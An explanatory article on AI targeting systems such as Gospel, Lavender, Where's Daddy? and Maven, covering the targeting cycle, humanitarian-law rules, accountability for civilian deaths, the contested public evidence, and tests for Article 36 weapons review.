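# AI targeting systems as weapons, decision-makers or decision aids, and who answers for the attacks

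## How an attack is decided and where AI enters

AI targeting systems are software that armed forces use to find people, buildings and vehicles they might attack. The software searches satellite images, drone video, intercepted calls and other intelligence for possible targets, which people then accept or reject. The best-known examples are Gospel and Lavender, which the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) have used in Gaza, and the Maven Smart System, which US forces used in the war on Iran that began in February 2026. When an attack on a target suggested by such a system kills civilians, people want to know who answers for it, and part of the argument is about whether the software is a weapon, a decision-maker or a decision aid.

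Armed forces describe AI as a tool. The IDF (2024) called Gospel and Lavender "merely tools" that help analysts cross-reference intelligence, in a statement it revised as recently as October 2026. The IDF said that an analyst always identifies the target and an operational commander decides whether to strike. In a video that DefenseScoop reported in March 2026, Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the US campaign against Iran, similarly said that AI sifts the data and humans "always make final decisions on what to shoot".

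Critics object to these systems on different grounds. Human Rights Watch (2024), which has long sought a treaty ban on autonomous weapons, concluded that the Israeli tools are not weapons, autonomous or otherwise. It still found that they present similar problems, because users cannot check how the machine-learning tools reach their results and tend to trust them too much. An article in the online magazine Responsible Statecraft went further and described the approving officer as "ratifying a recommendation whose premises they cannot inspect", which comes close to saying that the machine decided. The article does not address the possibility that an officer who cannot inspect the software can still inspect the photographs and intercepts behind a particular target, as the IDF says its analysts must. In September 2026, witnesses before the US Congress made the milder point that human approval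 may not be enough to secure control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

According to *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the laws of war, holds that states should review some AI targeting software under weapons law, as they review new weapons. This includes software inside a weapon platform and software that influences how forces use their weapons.

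A targeting system can be classified in three ways. It is a weapon, or in the wider legal phrase a means or method of warfare, if it is part of the equipment or techniques a force fights with. It is a decision-maker if its output in practice determines who or what the force attacks. It is a decision aid if it informs a person who makes that decision and could have decided otherwise. The labels can overlap, so a system could be both a means of warfare and a decision aid. This is because "weapon" is a legal category, while whether a system decides or aids depends on what happens in a particular headquarters.

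### Support systems and autonomous weapons

An AI decision-support system is software that uses AI to give people information, predictions or recommendations for a military decision, and does not itself apply force. An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects targets and applies force to them without further human action. Blanchard and Bruun distinguish the two by how an error leads to harm. An autonomous weapon system that mistakes a civilian for a fighter attacks him unless something intervenes, whereas the same mistake by a decision-support system harms him only if a person believes the output and acts on it.

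Autonomous weapons and decision-support systems can both work without AI, so its presence does not distinguish them. Some writers count landmines as autonomous weapons, and armed forces used decision-support software for decades before machine learning. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) gives the example of a program that calculates an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed. It applies a formula, so the same input always yields the same output. A machine-learning system builds its own model from examples. As the ICRC explained in its observations on *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions* (2024), a report it commissioned from Arthur Holland Michel, such a system identifies a missile by how closely an object matches those labelled "missile" in its training data. The result is a probability, and the user may have no way to see what produced it.

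The outputs also differ in how much they leave for the user to work out. A system may only describe, for instance by classifying a vehicle as an armoured fighting vehicle. The ICRC contrasts this with an output that gives 85 per cent confidence that the vehicle is a threatening enemy tank and advises a strike with long-range artillery. Both kinds of system are called "decision support", but Nadibaidze and colleagues warn that words such as "support", "aid" and "assist" presume a benefit. Such words describe what the designers intended, and the software may instead weaken its users' judgement.

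The same piece of equipment can also fall on either side of the line. The US Patriot air-defence system has a manual mode, in which an operator decides whether to engage the target the system has detected and selected, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which it engages without the operator. Blanchard and Bruun conclude from this that configuration, rules of engagement and command arrangements can determine what a system is as much as its design can.

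### The targeting cycle

The targeting cycle consists of setting aims, finding and listing targets, carrying out the attack and assessing the result. Blanchard and Bruun condense several doctrines into these four phases, while NATO doctrine divides the cycle into six. In practice the phases overlap and staffs go back and forth between them.

In this invented example, a coalition is fighting near a town. The enemy may be storing rockets in a warehouse on the edge of the town, across the street from a block of flats. The steps below follow NATO practice as *Lifting the Fog of Targeting* (Ekelhof, 2018) describes it, based on doctrine, training courses and conversations with more than fifty practitioners.

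**Setting aims.** Before anyone looks at the warehouse, NATO's member states, acting through the North Atlantic Council, set the political goals and approve broad sets of targets, such as military supplies and storage facilities. The joint force commander, who runs the campaign, turns these into military tasks, such as stopping rocket fire on an airfield. Blanchard and Bruun judged the use of AI at this level to be still more an aspiration than a reality, though wargaming software may influence the aims indirectly.

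**Finding and listing targets.** Analysts study the enemy's rocket supply as a whole, which can take months, and look for the points where an attack would do most to disrupt it. One of them notices trucks arriving at night and proposes the warehouse. Such a proposal that a person or object be considered for attack is a nomination, whether it comes from an analyst or from software. (NATO doctrine keeps the word for a later moment, when the air, land, maritime or special operations component puts forward a target that has passed its checks.)

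Other staff then vet the target by checking whether the intelligence is correct and the warehouse does what the analyst thinks it does. They also validate it by asking whether destroying it would serve the commander's objectives, whether the law and the rules of engagement allow it, and what would happen if it were left alone. A legal adviser and other specialists next brief the commander at a targeting board, and the commander may approve the target, reject it or suspend it until more intelligence arrives. Planners match a weapon to the building and estimate the likely harm to the people in the flats. The commander then gives final approval and assigns the task, in this case to the air component.

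The lawyer advises and the commander decides. *The Human Element in Decisions about the Use of Force* (Ekelhof and Persi Paoli, 2020) cites Article 82 of Additional Protocol I on this point. The article obliges states to make legal advisers available to commanders "when necessary" but does not give the advisers a veto.

The approver is the person who accepts or rejects a nomination before an attack, and there may be more than one. Under the procedure the IDF describes, an authorised intelligence officer approves the analyst's identification of a target, and an operational commander separately approves the strike. "A human approved it" could refer to either of them, and they may have looked at quite different material.

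AI has the most uses in this phase. A program could have flagged the warehouse because the traffic around it resembled the traffic around known depots, and could have ranked it above forty other buildings. Other programs could estimate how many people sleep in the flats, or suggest a bomb. According to Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, senior US officials said that the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets in Iran and to help choose the weapons. The disarmament group Mines Action Canada also places Lavender in this phase, describing it as software that does the work of an intelligence officer and has no part in guiding the weapon.

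Ekelhof put the share of targeting done by intelligence staff at roughly 85 to 90 per cent, so software that changes their work changes most of the process, even if it recommends nothing. *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026), a paper that urges people to discuss particular systems instead of "AI" in general, treats processing intelligence separately from nominating targets. For example, a program that only translates intercepted calls may lead an analyst to propose a warehouse as a target by mistranslating a call about "the delivery".

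**Carrying out the attack.** The air component's planners repeat the earlier steps in finer detail, and an aircrew flies the mission. A case study on the ICRC's blog, *Autonomous weapons: Operationalizing meaningful human control* (2018), follows an F-16 crew carrying GPS-guided bombs to a military compound. Although the target was chosen in advance, its surroundings keep changing as other people act. In the warehouse example, the pilot who releases the bomb may know little about how the building came onto the list, but the crew may be the last people able to notice that a crowd has gathered outside the flats.

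In this phase, AI decision-support systems can help by tracking a target or indicating which weapon is available. Israel's "Where's Daddy?" reportedly uses phone data to alert operators when a person on a target list reaches a given place. Autonomous weapon systems operate only in this phase. If the coalition sent a munition to circle over the road and strike any rocket truck its sensors recognised, people would have chosen the type of target beforehand, and the weapon would select the individual truck.

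Attacking the warehouse would be deliberate targeting, which staff plan in advance. If the rockets suddenly left by truck, the coalition would switch to dynamic targeting and make the same kinds of decision in much less time. Cooper said that AI can cut processes that took hours or days to seconds. The coalition could use the time saved to check the truck more carefully or to strike more trucks.

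**Assessing the result.** Analysts then try to establish whether the bomb destroyed the building, whether there were rockets inside, and whom the bomb killed. AI can help assess the damage. Harm to civilians is harder to establish, and Ekelhof notes that after air attacks this may require an inspection on the ground. The analysts report their findings to the commander, and these may change the aims set at the start of the cycle.

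### Three rules on attacks

International humanitarian law governs how forces fight armed conflicts and whom they must protect. Many of its rules on attacks are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the 1949 Geneva Conventions and applies to international armed conflicts. Israel and the United States have not joined the treaty, but the basic rules on attacks still bind them as customary law, which develops from what states generally do and accept as legally required.

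Three of those rules come up in every dispute about targeting software. *Distinction* means that a force may attack only fighters and military objectives, not civilians or civilian objects. The warehouse is a military objective only if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action and its destruction offers a definite military advantage. *Proportionality* forbids an attack when the civilian harm the attacker expects would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker anticipates, so even a warehouse full of rockets does not justify unlimited deaths in the flats. *Precautions in attack* require the attacker to do what is feasible to verify the target and to avoid or reduce harm to civilians, for instance by using a smaller bomb or waiting until the street is empty.

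The ICRC maintains that people must make these legal determinations, although they may use software to inform them. Proportionality shows why. A program can estimate that an attack will kill six people in the flats, but whether six is excessive depends on a judgement about whether destroying the rockets justifies those deaths, which the estimate does not include. Distinction looks more like a question of fact, and the two sides disagree about it most directly. Human Rights Watch describes Gospel as in effect a tool for determining which structures count as military. The IDF says Gospel suggests objects for research by an analyst, who then independently examines the basis for each suggestion. They disagree about what people do between the suggestion and the approval, and a description of the software alone cannot resolve this.

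### Four senses of accountability

Suppose now that the warehouse held flour, and that the bomb killed families across the street. "Who is accountable?" could mean four different things.

Who answers for an attack may be a question about the state or about individual criminal guilt. A state is responsible for the conduct of its armed forces, and if the attack broke international law, it owes a remedy, such as compensation. To convict an individual, a court has to establish what that person did and what he or she knew or intended. The state can be responsible for an unlawful attack even if no single officer did enough, or knew enough, to be convicted.

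A third meaning is the duty to investigate an attack and explain, for example, how a flour store came onto a target list. AI can make this harder. Blanchard and Bruun point to the opacity of the software and to the "many hands" problem, in which the result reflects choices by designers, developers and users at different times. Institutions can also require too little. Hudson (2026), in *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule*, objects that the Pentagon has no rule requiring a pause, an independent audit and a public accounting after grave civilian harm. The last meaning is moral blame, which people may assign or withhold regardless of what a court decides.

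How the software is classified may matter for one of these and not for another. If it counts as a weapon, the state must review its lawfulness before using it, and breaches its own duty if it doesn't. A criminal court would still need to find out what the commander knew about the flour. If the software was in effect the decision-maker, people may think less harshly of an approver who had seconds to look and no access to the evidence, or more harshly of whoever set up the work that way. The approver's legal duties would not change because, as the ICRC insists, nobody can transfer them to a computer program.

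## What is known about Gospel, Lavender and Maven

Most of what the public knows about Gospel and Lavender comes from Israeli intelligence personnel who spoke anonymously to journalists, and from the IDF, which disputes much of what they said. Outsiders cannot fully check the reported claims without access to the software, as the British defence institute RUSI acknowledged in *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*. Maven is easier to describe because US officials and its main contractor, the data company Palantir, have shown publicly what it can do, but they have not shown how often it is wrong.

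### Gospel

Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, suggests buildings and other structures as possible targets. The IDF says it combines data from many datasets to identify objects that are more likely than others to be linked to an armed group. The data are intelligence that analysts have already gathered, assessed and sorted. The IDF uses satellite and aerial images, intercepted communications, informants, sensors, enemy documents and open sources for targeting in general, but it has not said which of these go into Gospel or how the program ranks buildings.

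An analyst then checks the suggestion against its sources and any other relevant information before the intelligence officer and the operational commander separately approve it.

*'A mass assassination factory'*, an investigation published in November 2023 by +972 Magazine and its Hebrew-language partner Local Call, draws on interviews with seven current and former members of Israel's intelligence community. One had worked in the Targets Administrative Division, a unit of several hundred people that the army set up in 2019 to produce targets faster with AI. This person said that the staff worked from a checklist, had "no time to delve deep into the target", and felt that their superiors judged them by the number of targets they produced. A former intelligence officer said that a person looks over each target before an attack but need not spend long on it.

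The interviewees also said that Gospel recommends attacks on the private homes of suspected members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Five of them confirmed that the file on each home includes an estimate of how many civilians an attack would kill. According to one, a general directive such as "Collateral Damage 5" authorised strikes on every file with an estimate of five deaths or fewer. Under such a directive, a human would decide once for many homes, and Gospel would supply the large number of files to which officers could apply that decision.

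The most openly sourced figure on Gospel comes from Aviv Kochavi, a former IDF chief of staff. He told the Israeli news site Ynet in 2023 that the army had at times produced 50 targets a year in Gaza, whereas during the 2021 operation "the machine produced 100 targets in one day". Kochavi was in a position to know, but he had a reason to promote a unit created under his command. He did not make clear whether he was counting the program's suggestions or the targets that analysts had accepted.

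Intelligence sources told +972 Magazine that the Israeli air force ran out of targets of military value in earlier wars, after attacking 100 to 200 targets a day for three weeks in 2014 and ten days in 2021. After the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, the IDF struck 15,000 targets in 35 days, or about 430 a day. The total had passed 22,000 by mid-December, according to OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023). Nobody has published how many of these strikes began with a suggestion from Gospel, so the faster pace may also reflect a wider choice of what to attack.

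The IDF has changed how it describes Gospel. In November 2023 its spokesperson said that the system enabled "automatic tools to produce targets at a fast pace". By June 2024 the IDF insisted that its tools could not "select or generate targets on their own". The two statements are compatible if "targets" in the first meant candidates for an analyst to examine, but the IDF itself has described Gospel as producing targets, not only hostile journalists.

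### Lavender and Where's Daddy?

Lavender marks people instead of buildings. The main source on it is *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), a second investigation for +972 Magazine and Local Call. Yuval Abraham interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war and had first-hand involvement with AI targeting. The Guardian's parallel report is not independent confirmation, because +972 Magazine had shared the officers' accounts with the newspaper. Fortune (2024) also covered the story but could not verify it.

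According to the officers, Lavender takes in surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents. The army trained it on data about known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad to find the same characteristics in other people. It then gives almost every resident a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they are to belong to an armed group. The officers did not list the characteristics. Abraham took some examples from a 2021 book in which the commander of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, proposed a machine of this kind. They include sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and moving house often. It is not known whether Lavender uses any of these.

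Somebody has to decide what score is high enough. If, to take a hypothetical example, the army marked everyone who scored above 90, lowering the threshold to 80 would add people who resemble known members less closely. The list would grow and the share of mistakes on it would probably rise, even though the program and its data had not changed. The definition used in training also affects who is marked. One source complained to Abraham that the army had used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and had included civil defence workers in the training data.

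Once Lavender had marked someone, an officer checked the name, and others found the person's home, estimated the civilian harm and chose a bomb. The three best-known numbers about Lavender all concern the marking and the officer's check.

+972 Magazine's sources said that in the first weeks of the war Lavender marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. One source told the Guardian that this was the number "at its peak" and that it kept changing with the definition of a Hamas operative, according to Arab News' *Israeli AI used to identify 37,000 targets in Gaza*. The figure rests on the memory of unnamed officers, and no document is public. It is a count of people marked at one time and does not show how many of them the IDF attacked. Its size is at least plausible, since +972 Magazine had earlier reported an Israeli estimate of about 30,000 Hamas members.

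Lavender's reported error rate of about 10 per cent comes from an internal army check that Abraham's sources described to him. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people Lavender had marked, and judged that it was right about their affiliation with Hamas in 90 per cent of cases. The army then approved wide use of its lists. A sample of that size can fix a rate to within a few percentage points, so chance is not the main concern. The staff may have checked Lavender against files that drew on the same surveillance, in which case they would have missed errors common to both. Affiliation with Hamas is also broader than membership of its military wing, and to target someone, the IDF's own rules require membership of that wing or direct participation in hostilities.

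If the error rate had held for all 37,000 people, Lavender would have marked about 3,700 of them wrongly. This is only a calculation, because changing the threshold would have changed the error rate. The sources said Lavender sometimes mistakenly marked police officers and civil defence workers whose communication patterns resembled those of militants. They said it also marked militants' relatives, people who shared a militant's name and nickname, and people using a phone that had once belonged to a militant.

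One officer said he normally spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to make sure that the person was a man, since the armed groups have no women in their ranks. He told the Guardian that he had "zero added-value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". The 20-second figure is weaker evidence about the army as a whole than the other two figures, because it is one man's account of his own habits. Checks that short would save a lot of labour. At 20 seconds a name, one officer could get through 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or five working weeks, whereas at an hour a name the list would take more than eighteen years of full-time work.

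Where's Daddy? tracked people who had already been marked. Officers entered their names, and the software sent an alert when one of them arrived at a given place, often the family home. Abraham quoted an intelligence officer, "A.", who said that the army preferred to strike suspected operatives at home because it was easier to find and bomb them there. Where's Daddy? did not assess who these people were, so if Lavender had marked the wrong man, the software could still send an accurate alert that he had come home. The tool could also add its own error, because hours might pass between the alert and the bomb. Sources described strikes that killed a family after the man had left.

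Human Rights Watch examined four digital tools that Israel has used in Gaza, including Gospel and Lavender, and found that all four relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. This criticism applies even if officers follow every procedure, because a careful analyst who checks a tool's output against the same poor data may confirm its mistakes.

### The Israeli military's account

The IDF rejected the story in a written reply to the Guardian in April 2024. It said Lavender was "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence on members of armed groups, and that the IDF used no AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether a person is one. In a longer statement in June 2024, the IDF called Lavender a general-purpose database, regularly updated and verified, and said that a person's presence in it is not enough to make him a target. It also said Gospel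 and Lavender make intelligence analysis more accurate. The statement was updated in October 2026 but still gives no threshold, error rate or rejection rate.

The accounts agree more than the public argument suggests, as this comparison shows.

| Point | Officers quoted by +972 Magazine | IDF | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use | Intelligence staff use Gospel and Lavender when they look for targets in Gaza. | The same. | Agree |
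| Final approval | A person approves each strike. | An operational commander approves each strike. | Agree |
| What Lavender does | It scores residents by how likely they are to be militants. | It is a database, and no AI system predicts who is a terrorist. | Conflict |
| Weight of a marking | Early in the war officers could adopt the list without examining the raw intelligence. | Neither tool can be the sole basis for identifying a target. | Conflict |
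| Human check | Often very short; one officer spent about 20 seconds. | An analyst independently examines each target, and an intelligence officer approves it. | Conflict |
| Errors | Lavender was wrong in about 10 per cent of cases. | The tools reduce errors. | Conflict in tone, but the IDF gives no rate |
| Civilian harm | Commanders set numbers in advance for whole classes of target. | Staff assess each strike individually and never by category. | Conflict |
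| Attacks on homes | Where's Daddy? helped the army to strike people at home. | The IDF rejects any claim of a policy to kill tens of thousands of people in their homes. | Conflict on policy; neither IDF statement mentions Where's Daddy? |

Some of these conflicts may arise because the IDF mostly describes what its standing procedure requires, while the officers describe what they did during a few weeks when, as one told the Guardian, superiors kept shouting for more targets. Both accounts could be accurate if the rules required analysts to examine every target independently but many did not. Practice may also have varied. RUSI noted that procedures are thought to differ between sectors and commanders in Gaza, so the officer who took 20 seconds and an analyst who took a day could both be telling the truth.

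That explanation does not work for the score, because the army either had software that rated people by their likelihood of being militants or it did not. Calling the system a database does not settle this, since a database can store scores. The officers' account is detailed and several of them gave it, which counts in its favour. The IDF's denial is specific and on the record. An outsider could settle the matter by looking at the fields in the database, but the IDF has not allowed that.

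Less is known about the systems Israel has built since. Colonel Rotem Beshi, who heads the military's data and AI unit, described one called LOCHEM in an interview reported in All Israel News' *AI boosted Israeli Air Force capabilities during Iran war*. LOCHEM manages planning for strikes on Iranian targets, and Beshi said it helped decide priorities. It therefore seems to be used at a later stage than Gospel and Lavender, which propose targets.

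### Maven Smart System

The Pentagon founded Project Maven in 2017 to bring AI to its forces. Drones over Iraq and Afghanistan had been recording more video than analysts could watch, and object-recognition software could screen it first. Google withdrew from the project in 2018 after employees protested, and Palantir soon replaced it as the main industry partner. The military tried early Maven tools in Somalia, where Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, found no evidence that they reduced civilian harm.

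"Maven" now refers both to the whole programme, including the models that recognise objects in images, and to the Maven Smart System, the platform on which users see those detections alongside other intelligence and act on them. The fullest public description is *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, by two researchers from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. The paper draws on public demonstrations, press reports, Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven* and unpublished Palantir documents, so much of its information comes from the people who make and run the system.

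US Central Command, which is responsible for the Middle East, connected 179 data sources to the platform in 2024 and has added more since. According to Klare, in Iran these included radar signals, satellite and drone images and electronic communications. Before the platform, people collected such material from separate systems, sometimes on paper. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first directed Project Maven, said staff spent 97 per cent of their time gathering data and 3 per cent analysing it.

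In the Pentagon's demonstrations, a strike goes roughly as follows. A computer-vision model finds a vehicle in a drone feed and draws a yellow box around it. An analyst confirms or corrects the label. The user selects the vehicle as a target, and an algorithm proposes aircraft or other weapons that could hit it and ranks them by time to strike, distance and fuel. The user picks one, orders the strike, and watches the result on the same screen. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said this work used to take eight or nine systems, and that people moved detections between them by hand.

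The demonstrations show the human steps. In the first, an analyst confirms that the box contains a truck, but this does not establish that the truck is a military objective. Somebody still has to establish that, and a demonstration of the interface cannot show how carefully they do it during a war.

OODA Loop reported that three people familiar with Maven told the Washington Post it provided real-time targeting and target prioritisation in Iran. According to Hvylya's summary of the same article, Maven suggested targets, supplied their precise coordinates and ranked them by importance. If the sources are right, Maven does more than rank aircraft for a target that a person has picked; it affects which objects people consider and which they consider first.

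Large language models, which work with ordinary text, were added to Maven later. Users can question them about documents and detections, and a former Maven technology chief told Manson that they can help analysts interpret an enemy's intentions and develop courses of action. Anthropic's Claude has done this work so far. In 2026, after a dispute with Anthropic over limits on how it could use Claude, the Pentagon ordered its contractors to remove the model. Other companies have agreed to supply models for classified networks, though CSIS could not establish which would go into Maven. A central component of Maven could therefore change while the system keeps its name, and test results for one version might not apply to the next.

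The evidence that Maven speeds up targeting is fairly good. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps matched the performance of a highly regarded targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, using about 20 people instead of more than 2,000. An unnamed official told Manson that language models made targeting five times faster, in addition to a tenfold gain from computer vision. CSIS concluded that Maven can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality". But its figures measure staff and time, and it gives no error rate to support the claim about judgement.

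Maven has spread quickly. It reportedly had more than 20,000 users in May 2025. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that a senior Pentagon official put the number at about 50,000 in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September. In March the deputy defence secretary ordered officials to make it a programme of record, which gives it a lasting place in the budget. In October the Marine Corps opened it to all its commands, according to *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026). Some people use Maven for work other than choosing targets, such as deciding what intelligence they may share with allies, so the user count is a poor guide to how many people approve strikes.

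Maven's largest known use is in the war on Iran. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times what CSIS considered possible before Maven, and more than 13,000 in 38 days, or about 340 a day. The White House count, reported by Klare, included more than 2,000 command-and-control targets, 1,500 air-defence targets and 1,450 targets in Iran's industrial base. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) summarises a Bloomberg report that Maven cut the time needed to list proposed targets from hours to minutes, and that its first-day recommendations included the site of a school in Minab.

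It is harder to say how many of these strikes happened because of Maven. Hudson, citing Reuters, wrote that Maven supported almost all of 13,500 US strikes. "Supported" could mean that the software found a target nobody had noticed, or that it displayed an air base planners had known about for decades and suggested which aircraft to send. In the first case the software influenced what US forces attacked, and in the second it mainly influenced how fast they attacked. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on Maven's performance in the war when Al-Monitor (2026) covered it in April. By September Stanley had publicly credited Maven with helping to strike the 13,000 targets, but he did not distinguish between the two cases.

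In July Admiral Cooper, the US commander, reportedly told Washington that the designated targets in Iran were mostly exhausted (O'Connor, 2026, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*). Software can find military objectives sooner, but it cannot add to the number that exist. When they run low, a force has to wait for new ones, or keep up the pace by striking old ones again or accepting weaker candidates.

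### What the armed forces have not published

Neither Israel nor the United States has released the facts that would show whether any of these systems is a decision aid or in effect a decision-maker.

An approver sees only the people or objects that pass a system's threshold. For Lavender, a record of the threshold would include the score at which it marked a person, who set that score and when it changed. For Maven, the threshold would be the confidence a model needs before it draws a box around an object or recommends a target. Whoever sets the threshold has therefore already made a choice about thousands of people or objects, perhaps months earlier and without looking at any of them.

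The rates of approval and rejection are also missing. An approval rate of 99 per cent could mean that reviewers were rubber-stamping the suggestions or that the suggestions were excellent, so it has to be read together with the error rate. Suppose that Lavender marked 1,000 people and was wrong about 100 of them. Reviewers who rejected 150 names might have caught all the mistakes, but reviewers who rejected only 10 would have let at least 90 through, however long they spent on each name. The figures would be more useful if the army published them separately for analysts and commanders, and for targets that people had proposed without the software.

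Logs would show which version of the software was running in a particular case, how old its data were, what appeared on the screen, and which underlying sources the reviewer opened and for how long. They matter especially for Maven, whose users share a live view that changes as new data arrive. Unless the system saves what it displayed, an investigator cannot later see what the approver saw. Logs could also show where each target came from, and so how many of the 13,000 targets in Iran began as Maven recommendations.

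Armed forces have a reasonable case for keeping some of this secret. If Hamas knew which habits raised a person's score, its members could change them, and a published threshold might help them too. The case is much weaker for withholding the number of suggestions analysts rejected last year, since an enemy could learn almost nothing from it about how to hide.

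## When software counts as a weapon, means or method of warfare

Lawyers can partly classify these systems without the unpublished records, because the legal categories depend mainly on what a system does and how a force intends to use it. The categories come from Article 36 of Additional Protocol I. When a state studies, develops, acquires or adopts "a new weapon, means or method of warfare", it must determine whether using it would "in some or all circumstances, be prohibited" by the Protocol or by other international law that binds the state. Lawyers call this check a legal review.

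The treaty defines none of the three terms. According to Klonowska, a researcher at the Asser Institute in The Hague, the drafters left them open to stop states from avoiding the duty by inventing new kinds of equipment or renaming old ones. As a result, states and scholars still disagree about what the duty covers.

"Weapon" is the easiest of the three terms to define. Buchan (2026) explains in *Artificial intelligence and the article 36 legal review* that most lawyers accept that a weapon is an instrument a force can use to carry out an attack. The Protocol defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary, whether in offence or in defence". Violence here includes killing or injuring people and capturing, destroying or neutralising objects. Some states also count harm that stays inside a computer, such as the deletion of data.

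"Means" once meant little more than "weapons". On the older reading, a weapon's design was the means and the expected way of using it was the method. Many writers now use "means" for equipment that is not itself a weapon but contributes directly to a force's ability to attack. A method is the general way a force uses its weapons or other means, such as high-altitude bombing or, in one of Buchan's examples, attacking with swarms of AI-enabled drones. He limits methods to "structural" uses, which excludes the tactics that troops choose on the ground.

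### Five tests

The narrowest test comes from a US Army regulation of 1979, which Buchan quotes. It defined a weapon system as the weapon and the components it needs to operate, but only those with "a direct injuring or damaging effect on individuals or property". An artillery shell passes this test, but the computer that aims the gun does not, even if the crew could hardly hit anything without it. The U.S. Army's *Legal Review of Weapons and Weapon Systems* (2019) has since replaced the regulation, so the old wording is not a guide to current US practice.

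The U.S. Department of Defense also limits what it reviews. Answering questions from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), it cited a directive that requires review of "weapons or weapons systems". Buchan notes that this leaves out other means and methods of warfare. For the Pentagon, then, the question is whether Maven is part of a weapon system.

The Netherlands and Switzerland offered a broader account of weapon systems in a joint paper for UN talks on autonomous weapons in 2017. They wrote that reviewers of a missile system must consider a targeting sensor installed as part of it, or "perhaps as a critical component". Under this test, a component that does not itself injure anyone is still reviewed if it belongs to a system that does. They did not say how to treat equipment separate from any weapon, and they wrote that what else counts as a means of warfare was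 "up for debate".

Much of the later debate relies on a definition from McClelland (2003), in *The review of weapons in accordance with Article 36*. McClelland was the British Army lawyer who reviewed new land equipment, but he wrote the paper in a personal capacity. He proposed reading "means" and "methods" together to include equipment that is not a weapon but has "a direct impact on the offensive capability of the force". His example was a mine-clearance vehicle, which does not fire at anyone but allows an attack to proceed.

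McClelland also considered software, at a time when armies were starting to link their communications into networks. He thought a system counted as a means or method of warfare if it analysed target data and provided "a target solution or profile", because it was then an integral part of the targeting decision. He did not count a system that only plotted the positions of military units from data it had not altered, or only passed data from one place to another. He also excluded tactics and rules of engagement, which change with each operation.

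Klonowska and Buchan both use McClelland's wording to define "means" alone, although he wrote it for "means" and "method" together. The change matters for targeting software such as Gospel because, on McClelland's approach, a reviewer never has to decide whether the software is a means or a method. Much of the later disagreement is about that question.

Klonowska proposed four criteria in 2022. A reviewer would ask whether using the item could break international law, and whether the item will be integral to critical military decisions such as targeting. The third criterion is whether the item interprets, translates or filters information so that people can act on it. Software that recognises targets in a video feed does this, but a camera that only shows the feed does not. Finally, the force must intend to use the item in the conduct of hostilities, which excludes, for example, a program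 that schedules repairs to barracks.

The criterion about breaking the law is an awkward test for whether software needs a legal review, because the review exists to determine whether the software would break the law. It makes more sense as a check for a plausible risk of a violation. Almost any targeting tool would meet that standard, so the other three criteria mostly determine which tools need review.

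The ICRC's *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) classifies AI built into a weapon as a means of warfare, and AI that influences how forces use weapons as a method. In the annex, which is more cautious, the ICRC says states must review decision-support software that is part of a weapon system, or part of how they design or expect to use one. For all other AI involved in decisions to use force or detain people, it asks states to consider a review at least as good practice. The ICRC therefore seems to accept that some software could inform an attack and still fall outside the legal duty to review, but it gives no example. Blanchard and Bruun noted in 2025 that states and experts had not yet examined the ICRC's position systematically.

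The word "new" in Article 36 also matters for software because its makers can change it every week. Buchan counts an existing system as new again after a material change. That includes altering a network defence program so that it pursues attackers into their own networks, but not making a drone lighter to save fuel. Lowering Lavender's threshold would be harder to classify because the program itself would not change. The ICRC would require an updated review whenever a modification alters a system's "function or effects", and a lower threshold changes the effects.

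### Six items compared

The table applies the five tests to a digital map, a radar, Iron Dome and the three Israeli targeting tools. The map shows terrain and the unit positions that people have entered. The radar tracks aircraft. Iron Dome is Israel's defence against rockets and mortars. According to Buchan, it identifies an incoming projectile, predicts whether the projectile will hit a populated area, works out when an interception would be safe given the falling debris, makes the final decision to engage, and steers the interceptor missile in flight.

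Most of the answers are inferred from the wording of the tests, whose authors did not apply them to this list. "Yes" means the item falls under Article 36 as a weapon, means or method of warfare.

| Item | US Army (1979) | Netherlands and Switzerland | McClelland | Klonowska | ICRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital map | No | Only as part of a weapon system | No, if it displays data unaltered | No, because it does not interpret the data | Only if a weapon relies on it or it shapes a weapon's use |
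| Radar | No | Yes, as part of a weapon system | Yes, if it analyses target data; no, if it only passes data on | Yes, if it turns signals into targets people can act on | Yes, if part of a weapon or if it shapes a weapon's use |
| Iron Dome | Interceptor yes; radar and software no | Yes, as a whole | Yes, as a weapon | Yes, as a weapon | Yes; its AI is a means |
| Gospel | No | Not part of a weapon system; otherwise open | Yes | Yes | Probably, as a method |
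| Lavender | No | Not part of a weapon system; otherwise open | Yes, if it scores people; doubtful, if it only stores records | Yes, if it scores people; doubtful, if it only stores records | Probably, as a method |
| Where's Daddy? | No | Not part of a weapon system; otherwise open | Arguable, because an alert does little more than pass on a location | Yes | Yes, as a method |

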